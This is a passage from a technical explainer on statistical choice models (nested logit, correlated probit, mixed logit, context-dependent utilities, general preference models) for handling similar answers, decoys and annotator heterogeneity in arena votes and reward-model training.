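|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.35 |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 50% | Just over 25% | Just over 25% | Nearly 0.69 |

When only B and B2 are on offer, there is one group to choose from, and the log-odds of B over B2 are (u(B) − u(B2))/λ, so the decisiveness multiplier is 1/λ. The multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 that Bakshi and colleagues estimated from the 2024 arena votes correspond to λ values of 0.73, 0.79 and 0.89.

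In the three-answer experiment with language-model judges, Bakshi and colleagues found that λ values fitted to pairwise votes predicted choices among three answers worse than the plain Luce formula did for three of the four judges. When they fitted λ directly to the three-answer choices, it was below 1 in seven of eight combinations of judge and type of relation. In five combinations, the interval excluded 1. The eighth combination, Claude Haiku 5.5 judging models of different sizes, had a λ of 1.21, which is outside the range the choice model allows.

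The model can also describe copies of unequal strength. In the Jev study, the average shares before and after the researchers added a paraphrase give a λ of about 0.17. This is close to full substitution, even though the paraphrase was less popular than the original label. But the shares from one pair and one triple are only just enough to calculate the parameters, so the fit isn't evidence for the model.

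Someone has to choose the groups, and Luce independence still holds inside each one. Simple groups can't represent two kinds of similarity at once, such as when an answer shares its conclusion with one answer and its style with another. Using the same λ for all groups may also be too restrictive. The guide *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* fits the model to 452 decisions by Japanese firms about where in Europe to build a plant, with regions grouped by country. A single λ hardly improved on the Luce formula (a log-likelihood of −1727.0 against −1728.6). A separate λ for each country raised the log-likelihood to −1703.5, with values ranging from 0.18 for the Netherlands to 0.86 for the United Kingdom.

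### Correlated probit

In Thurstone's theory, each option has a fixed value plus random noise. The theory can represent similarity without groups if the noise of similar options is correlated. If the noise is also normally distributed, the model is called the *correlated probit*. *Random Utility*, an overview of choice models, gives the example of a traveller who values every form of public transport more for the same unobserved reason.

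Let options A and B have average values s(A) and s(B), and let the noise of each have variance σ² and correlation ρ. A wins when its value is higher, so only the difference matters. The variance of that difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

and A's win rate is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise that the two options share cancels out. A visitor who is in the mood for short answers likes two short answers more by the same amount, so the mood has no effect on the choice between them. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the averages, A wins 64% of the time if the noise is independent and 76% if the correlation is 0.75.

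Compared with pairs whose correlation is ρ₀, the decisiveness multiplier is

k = √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)).

If the noise for unrelated arena models is uncorrelated, Bakshi and colleagues' multipliers imply noise correlations of about 0.47 for versions of one model, 0.37 for different sizes and 0.20 for models from one lab. If unrelated models have a noise correlation of 0.3, these figures rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

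Correlated noise also splits votes in longer lists. If A, B and B2 have equal averages and only B and B2 are correlated, A's share of choices among the three is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

This equals 1/3 when ρ is 0, 42% when it is 0.75, and 1/2 when it is 1.

The model has many parameters. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues count n(n + 3)/2 for n options, which is 65 for ten options and 5,150 for a hundred. The shares also generally have no simple formula, so most methods estimate them by simulation.

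### Why correlations need choices among three

A 64% win rate for A over B fits a gap of 0.5 between their averages with independent noise, but it fits a gap of 0.25 with a correlation of 0.75 equally well. Win rates for more pairs don't resolve this. Three options have two gaps and three spreads, one for the difference between each pair. Multiplying all of these by a constant changes no choice, so four unknowns remain, but the three pairs supply only three win rates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same win rates for every pair.

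Choices among all three options add two more independent numbers. Together with the pairwise votes, they give the probability of every ranking. For example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability that B beats C, minus the probability that B is the best of the three.

The proof that these probabilities are enough is geometric. Only the differences between the three values matter, so each chooser can be represented by a point on a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of options that can tie, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The choosers have a bell-shaped distribution over the plane.

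1. Rescale the plane so that the cloud is round. The share of choosers on each side of a line is a pairwise win rate, and it gives the distance from the centre of the cloud to that line.
2. With those distances known, the share of choosers in the wedge between two lines gives the angle between them.
3. The angles show how much the rescaling stretched the plane in each direction, and this determines the correlations.

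For more than three options, the same method applies to each triple. The spread of the difference between two options must be the same in every triple that contains both, which puts all the triples on one scale.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an estimation method that runs in a reasonable time. The number of choices it needs grows roughly with n²/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, and they prove that no method can do much better. But the guaranteed sample size also depends on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options, raised to the 24th power. Halving that probability multiplies the sample size by about 17 million, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many choices a real project needs.

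In the experiments, the models were fitted by maximum likelihood. Each person had ranked six options, and the task was to predict which of two they preferred, given their ranking of the other four. A plain logit has one score per option and can't use that ranking.

| Data | Plain logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, correlated | 50% | 51% | 67% |
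| Simulated, different averages, independent | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Simulated, different averages, correlated | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi rankings | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Netflix, films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens, films with at least 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |

The probit trained on pairs did worse than the plain logit on all three real datasets shown, and it learned false correlations in the simulation that had none. Training the probit on best-of-three choices removed this harm, but made it only slightly more accurate than the plain logit on real data. The researchers attribute this to large differences in average popularity. None of the datasets contained answers from language models.

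The correlations made more difference when the models were used to choose a menu. The plain logit picked fatty tuna and tuna as the two kinds of sushi that would serve the population best, though they appeal to the same people. The best-of-three probit replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive, and more people then found their favourite on the menu. A developer who shows users several suggested replies has a similar problem.

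### Mixed logit

The *mixed logit* assumes that each person follows the Luce formula with their own strengths:

P(A, S) = the average over people of [v(A) / (the sum of v over S)].

The earlier examples of annotators with different tastes and voters with different views of a lab's style were small mixed logits. They produced vote splitting and a decisiveness multiplier above 1 even though no one in them found similar options easier to compare. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the highest value, including the nested logit and the correlated probit. So a mixed logit that fits well doesn't show that stable differences among people caused the pattern.

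Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one pairwise choice from each person can't reveal how tastes vary, however many people take part. Suppose half of a group of annotators prefer longer answers and give strengths of 4, 1 and 1/4 to a long, a medium and a short answer. The other half give the reverse strengths. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when the annotators choose the best of all three, the long and short answers get 40.5% each and the medium one gets 19%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

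Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it is enough for each person to choose once among three options. Their result assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that these features vary enough across the lists.

Asking each annotator for several pairwise choices also helps. In the example, an annotator who compares the long answer with the medium one, and the medium one with the short one, will choose the longer answer both times or the shorter both times in 68% of cases. If nobody cared about length, the figure would be 50%. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a network uses several of an annotator's choices to infer a description of their tastes, which it passes to the reward model.

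Chidambaram and colleagues' own method, EM-DPO, assumes a fixed number of annotator types. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training one language model per type, with more weight on the annotators who probably belong to it. A developer who needs a single model still has to combine the types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the best single model maximises the average reward across types, and that this requires extra information about the annotators.

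### Context-dependent utilities

If a decoy raises an option's share, the model has to let the added option change the values of the others. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do this with a number w(A, C) for how much C's presence adds to A's score:

P(A, S) = e^W(A, S) / (the sum of e^W(B, S) over all options B in S),

where W(A, S) is the sum of w(A, C) over the other options C in S. Adding C shifts the log-odds of A over B by w(A, C) − w(B, C), whatever else is in the list.

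Suppose A and B tie, and C is a decoy for A. Let w(A, C) be 0.4, w(C, A) be −3 and the other values zero. A then beats C 97% of the time, and B ties with C. When all three are available, A gets 58.7%, B 39.3% and C 2%. Adding C has raised A's share from 50%, an increase that none of the earlier models can reproduce.

The model adds up the effects of single options, so it cannot represent an effect that occurs only when two particular options appear together. It has n(n − 1) − 1 parameters, or 89 for ten options, compared with 9 for the Luce formula and 4,097 for a model with no restrictions. A simplified version describes each option with two short lists of numbers, so it needs fewer parameters when there are many options.

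Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from option sets of a single size can never determine these parameters. For example, if A, B and C receive 80%, 10% and 10% of choices from the triple, the model can still match any win rates for the three pairs. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, unless the two sizes are pairs and the complete set. They note that identifying even an equal mixture of two Luce populations requires choices from sets of two sizes when nothing is known about the options' features.

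Comparing this model's fit with that of the Luce formula also gives a test of independence. In simulations where independence held, this test, run at the 5% level, rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time. A test against the unrestricted model rejected it far too often.

Reward models have to score new answers, for which no w values exist. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, train neural networks to compute the effects from the options' features. One design scores each option against every other and averages the results. Another first summarises the whole list, then scores each option against the summary, which is faster for long lists. Either way, the same answer gets different scores in different lists, so developers who use such a score as a reward have to choose a fixed reference list for computing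 it.

### General preference models

A *general preference model* takes two answers together as input and returns the probability that the first is better. The only constraint is that the probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to one, so the model can represent cycles and any violation of the product rule.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same Llama 3 8B model and the same data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, the preference model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On the other three parts, they were within 2 points of each other. Seeing both answers at once may make errors easier to find, as it did for GPT-5 when it judged arena answers, so cycles need not explain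 the gain. Models of this type gained almost nothing on held-out arena votes, which involve no text.

The model does not predict choices from longer lists. To pick one answer from many, developers need another rule, such as a tournament or a maximal lottery.

### Changing the model or changing the data

| Failed test | Change to the data | Model to consider otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Votes between related models are too decisive | Collect direct votes on the pairs that matter | Nested logit, with groups fixed in advance |
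| Near-copies split votes in a list | Merge them, or show two answers at a time | Nested logit, or correlated probit if similarities overlap |
| Pooled odds move, but each annotator's odds don't | Collect several choices from each annotator | Mixed logit |
| A decoy raises another answer's share | Show every judge the same option set | Context-dependent utilities |
| Pairwise votes form cycles | Compare the finalists directly | General preference model |

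However independence fails, the easiest step is to record which options each judge saw, in what order, and an anonymous code for the judge. Nobody can reconstruct this information later, and most of these models can't be fitted without it. Datasets that keep only the pairs from a longer ranking no longer contain it.

Direct comparisons are the best remedy when few pairs matter, because each pair needs only a few hundred votes. But ten models form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an arena can't collect enough votes to directly compare every pair on its list.

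Showing the same options every time, such as the same two reference answers, keeps a context effect constant but does not remove it. The scores are comparable with one another, but a candidate that closely resembles a reference answer may still gain or lose from the resemblance. Merging near-copies removes the cause of vote splitting, but for free text someone has to decide how similar two answers must be before they are merged.

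A richer model is worth fitting when developers can't control the lists, as when customer-service agents choose from suggested replies, or when they need predictions for combinations that nobody has judged. They will need verdicts on some triples. If three answers are equally good, distinguishing a λ of 0.5 from the Luce formula takes about 640 independent verdicts on the pair and as many on the triple. Training an ordinary reward model on those triples with the softmax loss would bring back vote splitting, so it is safer to train the reward model on pairs and use the triples only to estimate similarity.

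Before relying on the new model, developers should test its predictions on lists of a size they left out of the fit. If it doesn't beat the Luce formula on those lists, or if the original shift was only about 0.10, it is reasonable to keep the simpler scores and report the size of the error.
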